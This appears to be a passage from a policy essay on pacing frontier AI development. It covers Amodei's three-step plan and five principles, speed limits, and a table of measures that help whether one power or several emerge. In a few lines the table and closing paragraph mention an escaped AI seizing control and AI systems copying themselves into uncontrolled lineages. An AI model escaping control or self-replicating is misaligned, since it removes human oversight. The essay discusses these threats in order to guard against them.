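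His September plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. This is a sensible way to begin a stag hunt, because a company loses little by granting access alone, and the evaluators can later show each company whether the others are keeping their promises.

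Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

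Speed limits might also affect how many powers survive. A lead of a few months matters less when progress is slower, so followers would have more time to catch up or form a coalition. But speed limits also favour developers who have not agreed to slow down. Amodei's outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Raschka estimates that the best downloadable model was 93 days behind the leaders in early December, so a 90-day wait could use up nearly the whole lead.

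Amodei's answer is to combine pacing with limits on chip exports to China, so the plan is partly a race. At home, he hopes companies will compete to be the most responsible. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice. This only works while people have several employers to choose from. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

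Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse and that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". But he notes that Anthropic is winning that race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. An agreement among the leading companies could protect them from newcomers as well as protect the public, so outside evaluators and elected governments would need real power over it. They may not get that power soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

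### What to do under either forecast

A strategy can combine racing with institution-building. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a mixed strategy would score 55 if consolidation came and 70 if plurality lasted. One of the pure strategies would do better in each case, but the mixed strategy would have a higher expected score than either whenever the probability of consolidation was between 40 and 89 per cent. Several measures suit a mixed strategy because they would help in both cases.

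| Measure | If one power emerges | If several powers last |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to verify an AI's goals | People can check a future singleton before it takes charge | Rivals can trust one another's commitments |
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Governments get early warning of a decisive lead | Each company can see whether the others are keeping to agreed limits |
| Better protection for model weights and computers | A thief or an escaped AI is less likely to seize control | One flaw is less likely to bring down several powers |
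| Limits on AI systems that copy themselves | The singleton's own parts are less likely to turn against it | Fewer uncontrolled lineages compete with people |
| Working alternatives to each supplier and system | Members can back out of a merger that goes badly | No single supplier can cut off all the others |

Verification probably deserves the most effort. Without it, rivals could not safely build a joint successor, and a singleton's builders would be guessing about what they had made. Verification also makes pacing agreements easier to reach, since each side takes less risk in trusting the other.

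Publishing model weights is harder to judge. It helps followers keep up and lets customers leave a supplier, both of which favour plurality. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so publication also makes limits on copying very hard to enforce. One compromise would be to test each model before publication for the properties that Rana and Singh propose measuring, such as whether it can start new copies of itself, and to withhold any model that could sustain a lineage without human help. The tests would have to include the tools and memory that users are likely to add, because a model that cannot copy itself alone may be able to do so with them.
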